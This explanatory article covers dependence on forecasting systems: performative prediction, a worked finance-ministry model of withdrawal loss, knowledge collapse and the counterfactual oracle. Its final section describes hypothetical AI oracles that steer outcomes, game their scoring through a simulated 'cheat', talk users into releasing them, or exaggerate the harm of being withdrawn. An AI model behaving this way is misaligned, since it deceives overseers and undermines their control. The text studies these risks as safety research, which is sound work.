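# Dependence on forecasting systems and predictions of collapse without them

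## Background: predictions that change what they predict

Governments, banks and hospitals use forecasting systems to make many of their decisions, and an institution that has done so for long enough can be harmed if its system disappears. For example, a finance ministry might use such a system to set taxes, spending and borrowing. An official asks the system what would happen without its forecasts, and it predicts that the economy would collapse. This prediction may well be accurate, because by then the ministry has few other ways to set a budget. It also gives the ministry a reason to rely on the system more. If the ministry does so, the system will predict a worse outcome the next time it is asked, and that prediction may again be accurate. Here, *predictor* means any system whose forecasts guide decisions in this way, whether an AI model, a statistical model, a market or a rating agency.

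Social scientists have worried for about a century about forecasts that alter the events they describe. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any sufficiently authoritative economic forecast would prompt activity that changed the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the later mathematics, that he concluded economic forecasting was therefore impossible with theory and statistics alone. He was right that forecasts can affect outcomes, but too pessimistic about how accurate they could still be.

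### Forecasts that cause or prevent their own outcome

A *self-fulfilling prediction* helps cause the outcome it states. The standard example is a bank run. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an invented bank, the Last National, which is solvent and doing well in 1932. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and local factory workers queue to withdraw their savings. The queue frightens other depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. Whoever started the rumour can then point to the failure as proof of having been right, a result Merton called a "reign of error".

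In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) makes that mistake part of the definition. People act on a belief, their action makes it true, and at least some of them conclude that it was true all along. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but Biggs does not count this as a self-fulfilling prophecy because nobody misunderstands why it happens. Biggs proposes a counterfactual test, which asks whether the outcome would change if the same people held a different belief. The Last National would have stayed open if its depositors had thought it sound. Merton also required the belief to be false at the start. The wider usage drops that condition, which is necessary in the ministry's case because a forecast of collapse without the predictor can be true when the official first reads it.

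Merton thought that institutions could break such loops, and cited bank suspensions as evidence. An average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after the government began to insure deposits, the average was 28. Other banking laws came in at the same time and the economy recovered, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of insurance. The mechanism is clear enough, though, since depositors whose savings are safe even if the bank fails have no reason to withdraw them because of a rumour.

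A *self-defeating prediction*, which Merton mentioned in a footnote, leads people to prevent the outcome it states. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts which patients will return soon after discharge. If staff respond to a high score by arranging follow-up care and the care works, the patient stays at home and the hospital records the prediction as an error. The paper contrasts this with a model that predicts death. If a high score leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies, the hospital records the prediction as correct. Neither example describes a particular patient, but together they show that ranking models by accuracy can put a harmful one above a useful one.

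### Fixed points

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that a forecaster of market prices can, in principle, allow for people's reaction to the forecast and still be right. In the same year, Herbert Simon showed this for election forecasts, where some voters rally to the predicted winner and others to the underdog. Let R(p) be the outcome after people react to a published forecast p. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p, and a value of p that satisfies this equation is called a *fixed point*.

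If forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then R has at least one fixed point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the proof as a drawing exercise. In a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, the diagonal marks where the two are equal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil or leaving the square must touch the diagonal. The graph of R is such a line, and each point where it meets the diagonal is a fixed point.

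A straight line is enough to show how differently such systems can behave. Let the outcome be

y = a + b p

where p is the published forecast, a is the outcome that follows a forecast of zero, and b is the strength of the reaction. Provided b is not 1, the fixed point is a / (1 − b).

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the fixed point is 2, because publishing a forecast of 2 produces an outcome of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. A forecaster who does not know the fixed point can approach it by publishing each outcome as the next forecast. Starting from 0, the next forecasts are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, with the error halving each time.

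With a = 0 and b = 1, the equation becomes y = p, so the outcome always matches the forecast. The forecaster sets the outcome by choosing the forecast, and so has a perfect record without needing to know anything about the economy.

When b = −2, people react against the forecast, and more than proportionally. If a = 3, the correct forecast is the fixed point, 1. A forecaster who starts at 1.1 and corrects in the same way as before will then publish 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and −2.2. The error doubles at every step, so honest correction leads away from the correct forecast.

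The existence of a fixed point does not mean that anyone will find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole function R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has its own fixed point. Palacio-Vera's model distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, from people who do the same, like depositors in a bank run. If nearly everyone does what they expect others to do, a fully believed public forecast can come true even when the forecaster could not have made a correct private one, and the only real obstacle is credibility. This situation is close to the case b = 1.

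Some work also questions whether a correct public forecast always exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a market economy with uncertainty, even an otherwise well-behaved one, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* disputes Simon's use of the theorem altogether. One complaint against Simon's proof was that it treats some quantities as continuous when they are not. The gaps between whole numbers hardly matter among millions of voters, but thresholds matter more. If school counsellors give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below some cut-off, a tiny change in the forecast can produce a large change in the outcome, which breaks the continuity the proof assumes.

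### Performative prediction

Machine learning theory usually assumes that a model does not change the source of the data it learns from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption and calls a prediction performative if it changes the data or outcome it concerns. For example, when a bank's model rates an applicant as risky and the bank charges a higher interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely.

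In their notation θ stands for the settings of a model, and D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use. The measure of error is the *performative risk*,

PR(θ) = the average loss ℓ(Z; θ) when the data Z come from D(θ).

The settings θ affect both the forecast and the data it is tested on, so a model can be good in two senses. A *stable* model has the smallest error on the data that its own use produces. Retraining on those data returns the same model, so it is again the fixed point. An *optimal* model has the smallest performative risk, which is the error of each model on the data that its own use would produce.

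Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a coin whose bias shifts towards the forecast. If the model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θ, the chance of heads is 1/2 + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's original bias towards heads and εθ is the shift caused by the forecast. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has θ = μ / (1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ / (1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the stable model forecasts heads with probability 63.3%, which matches how often heads come up. The optimal model forecasts 70%, and heads come up 65% of the time. Its forecast is five percentage points too high, but its average error is lower (0.230 against 0.232) because the higher forecast makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by fitting existing patterns *learning*, and reducing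 it by making outcomes more predictable *steering*.

Retraining leads to a stable model only if outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecasts. For the straight line above, with squared error, Perdomo and colleagues' condition reduces to b being between −1 and 1. They also give a case with no stable model, in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is a half or more and 1 otherwise. Retraining then produces forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

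In the coin example, the gap between stable and optimal forecasts is small. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic warned in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that it can be large. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Perdomo found an extreme case while settling much of Morgenstern's question. The positive result is that a forecaster can always learn efficiently to make accurate forecasts, even where the reaction to them changes abruptly, as long as outcomes are bounded and the forecaster may sometimes choose between forecasts at random. Accurate here means *calibrated*, so events with a forecast of 30% happen about 30% of the time.

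The negative result comes from a case where the event is one percentage point more likely than forecast after any forecast up to 50%, and one point less likely after any higher forecast. No single forecast is correct, but randomly mixing forecasts of 50% and slightly more is correct on average. The squared error of this mixture is about 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% for a fair coin and the worst possible in this problem. A constant forecast of 0 has an error of only 0.01, because the event then happens 1% of the time.

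A constant forecast of 100% also has an error of 0.01. If the event is a loan default, almost no borrowers default under one of these two forecasts and almost all default under the other, yet the error is the same. "Optimal" in this literature means optimal for the loss function that someone chose. A loss function can include the welfare of borrowers or patients, but plain forecast error does not.

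Accuracy after deployment is therefore poor evidence that a forecast did good, and it is not always good evidence for the forecaster's theory either. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, compares how probable the outcome is if the theory is true with how probable it is if the theory is false. When publication alone guarantees the outcome, both probabilities are 1 and the success is no evidence for the theory. When publication affects the outcome without guaranteeing it, it can strengthen, weaken or reverse the evidence. In Kopec's three-voter election, a win for the predicted candidate favours the analyst's theory by 3 to 1 if the forecast stays unpublished. If the analyst publishes it, the ratio becomes 2 to 1, 4 to 1 or 3 to 4, depending on how the voters respond.

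More data of the same sort may not help. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken a stable model to an echo chamber, since the data it generates give no reason to doubt it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that one can check a model's stability on data from that model alone, whereas its optimality depends on how the world would respond to every other model. Neither property implies the other. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) identifies situations in which ordinary records reveal how forecasts affect outcomes, but only if the institution logged the forecasts along with the outcomes, and few public datasets include forecasts.

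### Three meanings of "without the predictor"

All of this compares one forecast with another, but the ministry is asking about having no forecast. The straight line has no term for that, because p = 0 is a published forecast of zero. The ministry's question could also mean three different things. It could mean that someone hides one answer while the predictor still exists. This is Kopec's contrast between published and unpublished forecasts, and the idea behind a proposed way of training AI systems by *erasure*. It could mean *withdrawal*, where someone now takes the predictor away from a ministry that already relies on it. Or it could ask what would have happened if the ministry had never adopted the predictor.

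If the ministry misses one quarterly forecast, it can reuse the last one with almost no loss, but it may be unable to set a budget if it loses the predictor permanently. Had it never adopted the predictor, it would still employ the economists the predictor replaced, and might be doing about as well as it does today.

The basic theory of performative prediction cannot distinguish withdrawing a predictor from never having adopted one. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, the theory has the world respond to each model as if it were the first that anyone had deployed. But the past matters to the ministry because its *reliance*, the share of its decisions and skills that it has arranged around the predictor, builds up over years and does not disappear as soon as the predictor is withdrawn. Some extensions of the theory include the effects of the past, and any account of dependence needs something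 like them.

A forecast of collapse on withdrawal is a *counterfactual prediction*, a statement of what would happen under a condition that does not hold. Unlike Merton's rumour, which visibly brought down the bank, the ministry's forecast can make the collapse it predicts more likely without ever causing one. It can increase reliance on the predictor, yet it remains untested while the predictor stays in place. The size of the predicted collapse also does not measure how much the ministry has gained from the predictor, though an official may read it that way. That gain depends on what would have happened if the ministry had never adopted the predictor, and a forecast of withdrawal contains no information about that.

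## A worked case: a finance ministry asks what happens without its predictor

The argument that an accurate forecast of collapse can deepen the finance ministry's dependence has six steps:

1. The ministry uses the predictor's forecasts to set taxes, spending and borrowing.
2. Because it has the forecasts, the ministry gives up its other ways of making these decisions. It does not replace economists who leave, it stops maintaining its older models, and it writes budget rules that refer to the predictor's figures.
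3. Withdrawing the predictor would now do harm, because the ministry can no longer do the work without it.
4. When an official asks about withdrawal, the predictor forecasts this harm accurately.
5. The ministry treats the forecast as evidence of the predictor's value and relies on it more.
6. The ministry loses more of its own skills and methods, so the next accurate forecast is worse.

The same thing could happen with a spreadsheet if the ministry depended on it and someone used it to estimate the harm from losing it. The argument therefore does not require the predictor to lie, scheme or have any interest in staying in place, although some ways of rewarding forecasters do give them a reason to overstate the loss.

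The ministry can also lose its expert staff without deciding to. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) describes firms that hire fewer junior workers because AI now handles the routine work that used to train future experts. A ministry that did this could have capable senior economists and nobody to succeed them. The ministry's freedom to switch the predictor off does not help much. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system, and still find stopping it increasingly hard because it has no workable alternative.

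The fifth step is the most open to dispute, because a forecast that withdrawing the predictor would cause harm is as good a reason to prepare for withdrawal as to rely on the predictor more.

### Withdrawal loss and adoption gain

The following model is an illustration made for this text, and its numbers do not describe any real ministry. Let r be reliance, from 0 to 1, and let the economy's output be 100 if the ministry had never adopted the predictor. Output is then

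100 + g r with the predictor, and

100 − d r after its withdrawal.

At full reliance, g is what the predictor adds to output, and d is how far output falls below 100 if the ministry loses it. Two differences matter:

*withdrawal loss* = (100 + g r) − (100 − d r) = (g + d) r

*adoption gain* = (100 + g r) − 100 = g r

At full reliance (r = 1), a slightly useful predictor and a slightly harmful one compare as follows.

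| | Never adopted | With predictor | After withdrawal | Withdrawal loss | Adoption gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 2, d = 18 | 100 | 102 | 82 | 20 | 2 |
| g = −1, d = 18 | 100 | 99 | 82 | 17 | −1 |

Losing the useful predictor would lower output by ten times as much as adopting it raised output. The harmful predictor has made the ministry worse off, yet it can accurately forecast that withdrawing it would lower output by 17. The official cannot tell the two predictors apart by asking what output would be after withdrawal, since it falls to 82 either way.

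Economists have estimated both quantities for GPS, the American satellite navigation system. O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019) compared GPS with the technologies people would otherwise have used, and separately estimated the effect of an outage today. NIST, the US standards agency that sponsored the work, reports $1.4 trillion in benefits since the 1980s and a loss of $1 billion per day of outage. The first figure is a total over three decades and the second is a daily rate, so they do not show which quantity is larger.

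The report found that GPS had transformed the economy, but also that older systems such as Loran would have kept improving without it. These findings are consistent, although the RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, called the report's conclusions "seemingly contradictory" in a commentary. A good alternative that would have been developed without GPS lowers the gain from adopting GPS, because people would have had something else to use. It doesn't reduce the loss in an outage, because nobody actually developed it.

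The adoption gain can be negative even if the ministry is well informed and makes no mistake. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) shows how this can happen, using a model in which a manager decides how much a worker uses AI, knowing that the worker's skill grows with practice and fades with AI use. Suppose a fully skilled worker produces 100 without AI, and the AI tool helps experts and novices equally. With the settings used for one of the paper's graphs, the manager adopts the tool if its strength is above 75, but it raises output in the long run only if its strength is above 125.

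At a strength of 100, output in their equations starts at about 111 and falls to 98.4 as the worker's skill fades. If the manager then takes the tool away, output drops to 87.5, a withdrawal loss of 10.9. The adoption gain is −1.6. The manager still prefers to adopt because the benefit comes first and the manager gives later years less weight. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) also finds that AI assistance can lower long-run productivity, but only if people forget their skills fast enough.

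### The loop in numbers

To run the argument as a loop, suppose that reliance grows each year by

5 × (withdrawal loss / 100) × (1 − r).

The ministry's reliance on the predictor grows faster when the forecast loss is larger, and more slowly as fewer decisions remain to hand over. With g = 2, d = 18 and reliance starting at 0.2, the first forecast is a loss of 4. Reliance then rises by 5 × 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the next forecast is a loss of 7.2.

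| Year | Reliance | Forecast withdrawal loss | Adoption gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 11.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 16.6 | 1.7 |

Each forecast is correct when the official reads it and out of date a year later. The only fixed point other than zero is 20, which the forecasts approach as reliance approaches 1. The predictor does not get better at forecasting, since g and d stay the same throughout.

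The harmful predictor produces much the same pattern, and the ministry receives stronger warnings against dropping it as it does more harm. With g = −1, the forecast loss from dropping it rises from 3.4 to 5.7, 8.9 and then 12.5, while output with the predictor falls from 99.8 to 99.3.

The forecasts worsen as they do because the example assumes that reliance responds to the withdrawal loss, which the ministry treats as a measure of what the predictor is worth. The factor of 5 affects only the pace. If reliance responded to the adoption gain by the same formula, the useful predictor's forecasts would go 4.0, 4.3, 4.7, 5.0, and the ministry would rely on the harmful predictor less each year. If reliance stayed at 0.2, the forecast would be 4.0 every year.

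*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a very similar loop. People in the model hand more tasks to an AI system when it does better than they currently do unaided, and they lose skill as they hand tasks over. This comparison amounts to looking at the withdrawal loss. Nobody in the model issues a warning, so a ministry could enter the loop without asking the predictor anything. It would only need to keep comparing the predictor's forecasts with those of its own staff, who are getting less practice.

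The model has two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. With the AI's skill at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the paper's default rate of skill loss, someone who starts above 0.5 and delegates less than a third of tasks ends up fully skilled. Someone who starts below 0.5 and delegates more than a third ends up with no skill. If the share of delegated tasks never changes, there is one stable outcome. For example, a person who always delegates a fifth of tasks settles at two thirds of full skill. The trap therefore requires both loss of practice and reliance that responds to the growing gap between the AI's skill and the person's.

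The ministry example leaves out the possibility of becoming less dependent, because under its formula reliance cannot fall while the withdrawal loss is positive. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, staff who become better than the AI delegate less and improve further, although a more capable AI makes this outcome harder to reach. They also prove that people who start out less skilled than the AI eventually do worse with it than they would have without it. The proof assumes that practice alone leads to perfect performance and that the AI never performs perfectly. If a predictor forecasts better than any economist could learn to, the ministry may still become dependent on it, but the proof gives no reason to expect a long-run loss.

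### Building a fallback instead

Warnings of disaster often lead people to prepare. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives the example of flood forecasts that lead governments to build dikes. The ministry's equivalent of a dike is a fallback, such as staff, methods or rival systems that it keeps ready to replace the predictor. RTI International used its GPS estimate to argue for a fallback, concluding in *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy* that a loss of $1 billion a day far outweighs the cost of building backup systems.

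If a fallback cuts d from 18 to 3, the withdrawal loss at full reliance is 5 instead of 20. Under the same growth formula, the first four forecasts are 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7. The loop still runs, but slowly, and the forecast loss can never exceed 5. An accurate warning therefore need not make the next forecast loss much larger. The outcome depends on whether the ministry puts its effort into the predictor or the fallback, and the forecast supports either choice.

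The fallback also has to be worth its cost. Suppose the ministry loses the predictor for one year in twenty, either because it breaks down or because the government removes a working system, as the Pentagon did with the AI model Claude in 2026. The fallback saves 15 in that year, or 0.75 a year on average, so if an adequate one costs more than 0.75 a year, the ministry does better without it. Even with no fallback, adopting the predictor gains the ministry 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 18 = 1 a year on average.

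Ministers may spend too little on a fallback even when it is good value. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore 2026) describes economist Alex Tabarrok's argument that politicians can take too few precautions against disasters they foresee, because of how people are likely to respond to the warning and the expense. If a minister pays economists to stand by for ten years and the predictor works perfectly throughout, the minister has little to show for the money.

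*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) finds a related problem in a model of a firm whose AI outperforms its workers. Keeping the workers involved lowers output now but preserves their skills for when the AI fails. If workers cannot move to other firms, preserving skills is the only reason to involve them, and that reason weakens as the AI becomes more reliable. The same is true for the ministry. If it loses the predictor one year in a hundred, the same fallback is worth only 0.15 a year, so the ministry has little reason to prepare, however bad a failure would be.

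Some fallbacks are written into plans but would not work. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that human oversight protects a firm against losing its AI only if the firm has people who can still do the work without it and who practise often enough. A ministry might list a manual budget process in its emergency plan and believe that d is 3 when it is still 18. An accurate forecast of withdrawal would be useful here because it would put the loss at 20, showing that the fallback does not work.

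How the ministry uses the predictor day to day also matters. Singh and colleagues cite Lu and Tomlin (2025), who found that showing managers an AI's full demand forecast can reduce their effort below the level that keeps the AI valuable. Singh and colleagues also mention workplaces where people must commit to a judgement before consulting the AI. The ministry could have its economists finish their own forecast before they see the predictor's, which would keep them in practice and let the ministry compare the two.

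### Notice, and benefits that justify dependence

The figure of 82 describes output just after a sudden withdrawal, before the ministry starts to recover. Suppose rebuilding restores 6 points of output a year. After a sudden withdrawal, output is then 82, 88, 94 and 100 in successive years, a total shortfall of 36. With two years' notice, the ministry can start rebuilding while the predictor still runs, so output falls only to 94 before returning to 100, and the total shortfall is 6. The official should therefore ask how long the harm would last and how much notice the forecast assumes. RTI International similarly argues that the damage from losing GPS would depend on how quickly industries could go back to older technology.

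Advance notice is less useful if nobody remains who can teach the work. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) model people as relearning a skill at a speed that depends on how much of it they still have. They conclude that someone who has lost all of it would recover on a timescale of 100 divided by the learning rate, too slowly for any institution to plan around. This looks too pessimistic even for their own model, because solving their equation with no further AI use gives half of full skill after about 4.6 divided by the learning rate.

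In their simulations, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more skill than the baseline. The size of the effect is uncertain because they estimated how fast people forget from a single measured decline in each of four fields. But the direction is plausible, which suggests regular practice may be a better use of money than an emergency retraining plan.

Dependence can also be worth having. If g were 30 with d still at 18, the withdrawal loss at full reliance would be 48, but the ministry would gain 30 in every year the predictor worked. Let q be the share of years in which the ministry has to manage without it, with output at 100 − d in each of them. Adoption pays on average if

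(1 − q) g > q d, or q < g / (g + d).

The right-hand side is the adoption gain divided by the withdrawal loss. With g = 30, the ministry could lose the predictor in up to 62.5% of years and still gain from adopting it. With g = 2, the limit is 10%, or 40% with the fallback, before counting the fallback's cost. With g = −1, adoption leaves the ministry worse off even if it never loses the predictor.

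Caosun and Aral's model also has a range of AI strengths in which the gain in output outweighs the loss of skill. At a strength of 150, long-run output is 104.7 with the tool and 62.5 if the manager removes it. The worker is far more dependent than in the earlier example, but adoption has still raised output.

This is a good defence of relying on a predictor, but it depends on knowing g, which a forecast of withdrawal does not provide. The ministry also has the warning backwards. Under the formula, a larger withdrawal loss for a given adoption gain means that the ministry can tolerate fewer years without the predictor, which is a reason to rely on it less or to improve the fallback.

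### A model of collapsing knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies a similar erosion across a whole society. In their model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms, which is worth nothing without the general knowledge. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and adds slightly to what the profession knows, but is rewarded only for helping the patient.

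The AI gives advice about particular cases and, in the basic version, adds nothing to general knowledge. As its advice becomes more accurate, people have less reason to study cases themselves. General knowledge then shrinks because people discover too little to replace what goes out of date as the world changes.

Whether the stock of general knowledge, X, shrinks or disappears depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. The elasticity of effort, ε, is the percentage change in effort when its reward changes by 1%. When X is close to zero, maintaining it takes effort proportional to X², while people choose effort proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, chosen effort falls faster than required effort as X approaches zero, so a small stock shrinks to nothing. If ε is below 4, even a small stock recovers, although more accurate AI still lowers the level at which it settles.

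When ε is above 4, the outcome also depends on the AI's accuracy. Below a certain threshold, society can end up with either a high level of general knowledge or none, depending on how much it starts with, and above the threshold general knowledge always collapses. Long-run welfare rises with accuracy and then falls, peaking before the threshold. The peak may be close to it. As the community that shares knowledge grows very large, the accuracy that maximizes welfare approaches ε / (1 + ε) of the threshold, which is more than 80% when ε is above 4.

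Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that the model depends on an elasticity that Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure. Licensing, liability and reputation may keep doctors and lawyers studying even when AI answers well. Kallel and El Louadi also doubt the assumption that AI adds no general knowledge, because AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures have already added some. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this possibility in an extension of their model, where AI-generated data keeps knowledge at a low but positive level instead of letting it collapse completely.

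The evidence so far is partial. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public site for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers may have stopped reasoning through problems or moved that reasoning to private chats.

Each person in the model responds sensibly to better advice, but most of the harm falls on other people, so nobody can solve the problem alone. The ministry, by contrast, bears much of the harm from its own dependence and could pay for a fallback itself. Also unlike the ministry's case, nobody in the model forecasts what would happen without the AI, so no such warning leads people to use it more.

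If someone did make that forecast, it would move in the opposite direction from the ministry's. People in the model can go back to studying cases as soon as the AI disappears, but they cannot quickly restore general knowledge, and without that knowledge the AI's advice is of little use. In the equations, the immediate loss from withdrawal therefore shrinks as general knowledge erodes, and it reaches zero after a complete collapse because the advice is then worthless. An accurate forecaster in that society would give milder warnings as the damage grew, so a small withdrawal loss does not prove that an institution or a society has kept its skills.

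The remedies also differ. If general knowledge is already low, Acemoglu and colleagues' best policy is to suppress the AI's advice until people have rebuilt that knowledge, and then to limit the AI's accuracy permanently. Kallel and El Louadi think such limits are politically unrealistic, since no developer wants to make its own product worse, and prefer the model's other remedy, sharing human knowledge more effectively. Suppressing the advice is a temporary withdrawal, and it causes no welfare loss in the model because welfare is averaged over an unlimited future, so a transition of any finite length doesn't affect the average. The ministry's official, however, is asking how much harm that transition would do.

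## The counterfactual oracle: an AI that answers as if nobody will read it

The finance ministry's predictor could give only one accurate answer about its own withdrawal, and the harm came from how officials reacted to it. AI safety researchers have worried more about forecasts that influence outcomes so strongly that any of several answers would come true if given. An AI rewarded for accuracy could then choose among those answers, and so choose what happens. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, designed the *counterfactual oracle* to remove that choice. An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions, and a counterfactual oracle learns to answer as if nobody would read the answer.

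### Choosing which forecast comes true

Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening if an oracle forecasts 80%, and a 30% chance if it forecasts 30%. Either forecast would be correct. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, 2023) uses this example to distinguish two kinds of oracle. One reports its honest estimate and has no preference between the two forecasts, while the other tries to get the best score. Under squared error, the second oracle's average loss is 0.16 if it forecasts 80% and 0.21 if it forecasts 30%, so it forecasts 80%, whether the event is a recovery or a bank failure.

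LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares a predictor that makes its own forecasts come true to a Brazilian footballer at the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. The concern grows with the oracle's abilities. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) fear that a very capable predictor would steer towards stable worlds because they are easy to forecast, and note that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. People's reactions offer some protection, since people usually drop a plan that is forecast to end badly. But this only rules out futures that look bad to the people reading the forecast. It also fails when each person gains by acting on bad news, as when investors sell shares because prices are forecast to fall.

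An AI can come to influence events even if nobody rewards it for doing so. An oracle's own forecasts never affect the outcomes in its historical training data, so the data do not determine how it will behave once its forecasts do affect outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) adds that developers who keep whichever models perform best, or firms that compete with one another, could select for influence unintentionally. Hudson and Treutlein see some reason for optimism, because reporting an estimate is simpler than working out which report would score best. Historical data reward both equally, so training may well produce an oracle that reports its estimates honestly. An honest oracle would still need some way to choose between 80% and 30%.

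### How erasure works

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst about the oracle. They treat it as arbitrarily intelligent, able to talk its users into releasing it, and built so that escape is worth more to it than any other reward. Their design has five steps:

1. Someone asks for the value of a quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
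3. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Hiding it is an *erasure*, E, and happens only occasionally.
4. Without an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and its operators shut it down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. With an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome, measures F and scores the answer against it.

The design depends on an independence condition. Writing 𝔼 for an expected value,

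𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E) for every answer o.

In words, once the draw has hidden the answer, the expected outcome is the same whatever the answer was. If the score is −(F − o)², the expected score after an erasure is

−Var(F | E) − (𝔼(F | E) − o)²,

where Var(F | E) is the variance of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The oracle's answer affects only the second term, so its best answer is o = 𝔼(F | E), the expected outcome if nobody reads it. For an ordinary oracle the answer can change the variance too, which is why steering towards a predictable world would pay. An answer that tricked its readers into releasing the counterfactual oracle would earn nothing, because the oracle scores only when it has no readers.

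Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design as a model that keeps learning while in use, from examples selected at random. Because the selection happens after the oracle answers, the oracle cannot give one sort of answer when it will be scored and another when people will read it.

The design needs a scoring system that the oracle cannot manipulate, and an oracle that tries to score well only on the current question. Hudson and Treutlein point out that an oracle seeking accuracy across all its answers might distort one answer to get easier questions, or more questions, later. Such an oracle would also have a reason to exaggerate the harm of withdrawing it, because nobody would ask it questions after that.

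The method works only for questions whose outcomes can be observed when the answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if doctors try the treatment when the answer is hidden. The ministry's question about withdrawal doesn't qualify, because hiding one answer leaves the predictor in place, so there is no withdrawal outcome to score the answer against.

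### Two small experiments

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If the forecasts stay hidden, the companies' profits range from 25 down to 0 in steps of 1. If investors and customers read a company's forecast, it earns 70% of its hidden-forecast profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to forecast the hidden-forecast profits with almost no error, but the error in the forecasts people read never disappeared. For example, suppose a company would earn 6 with its forecast hidden, and the network forecasts 6. If people read that forecast, the company earns 7.8. The self-fulfilling forecast for the same company would be 10.5.

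Armstrong later compared four designs in a simulation. An oracle forecasts a number between −5 and 5, and its loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Outcomes vary at random around an average that depends on the forecast. Two forecasts, −2 and 4, are fixed points, meaning that each equals the average outcome it produces. Outcomes vary little at −2 and a lot at 4. Armstrong also added a forecast of 2.5 that always gets a perfect score, to represent cheating by hacking the system or tricking the user.

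The ordinary oracle did not account for its own influence and forecast the average of all past outcomes. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs, it settled at 4. In the rest, it stayed at −5, the lowest forecast allowed, and without that limit its forecasts would have fallen indefinitely. Its loss was lower while it was learning than after it settled.

The low-bandwidth oracle, from the same 2017 paper, can choose only from a short list of answers, in this case the eleven whole numbers. It tried them all and kept the one with the lowest loss, choosing −2 and −3 about equally often. When Armstrong lengthened the list to 101 answers, spaced a tenth apart, the oracle found the cheat and used it from then on. The counterfactual oracle learned only from the tenth of its answers that were hidden.

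| Design | Forecast it settled on | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 or −5 | 16 or 9 |
| Low-bandwidth, 11 answers | −2 or −3 | 1 |
| High-bandwidth, 101 answers | 2.5, the cheat | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 1 if hidden, 2 if read |

The figures in the last row follow from Armstrong's equations. After an erasure the outcome averages 1, so a forecast of 1 is as good as any forecast could be. When people read that forecast, the outcome averages 2, so the counterfactual oracle is slightly wrong about the world its readers live in. Even so, nobody should use the design with the perfect score instead. The counterfactual oracle never uses the cheat, because the cheat cannot work on a hidden answer.

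The simulation leaves out what matters most to the ministry, which is that the world can come to depend on having a forecast. When the simulation hides an answer, it sends out a zero instead, so a missing forecast has the same effect as a forecast of zero.

### When a hidden answer is itself a shock

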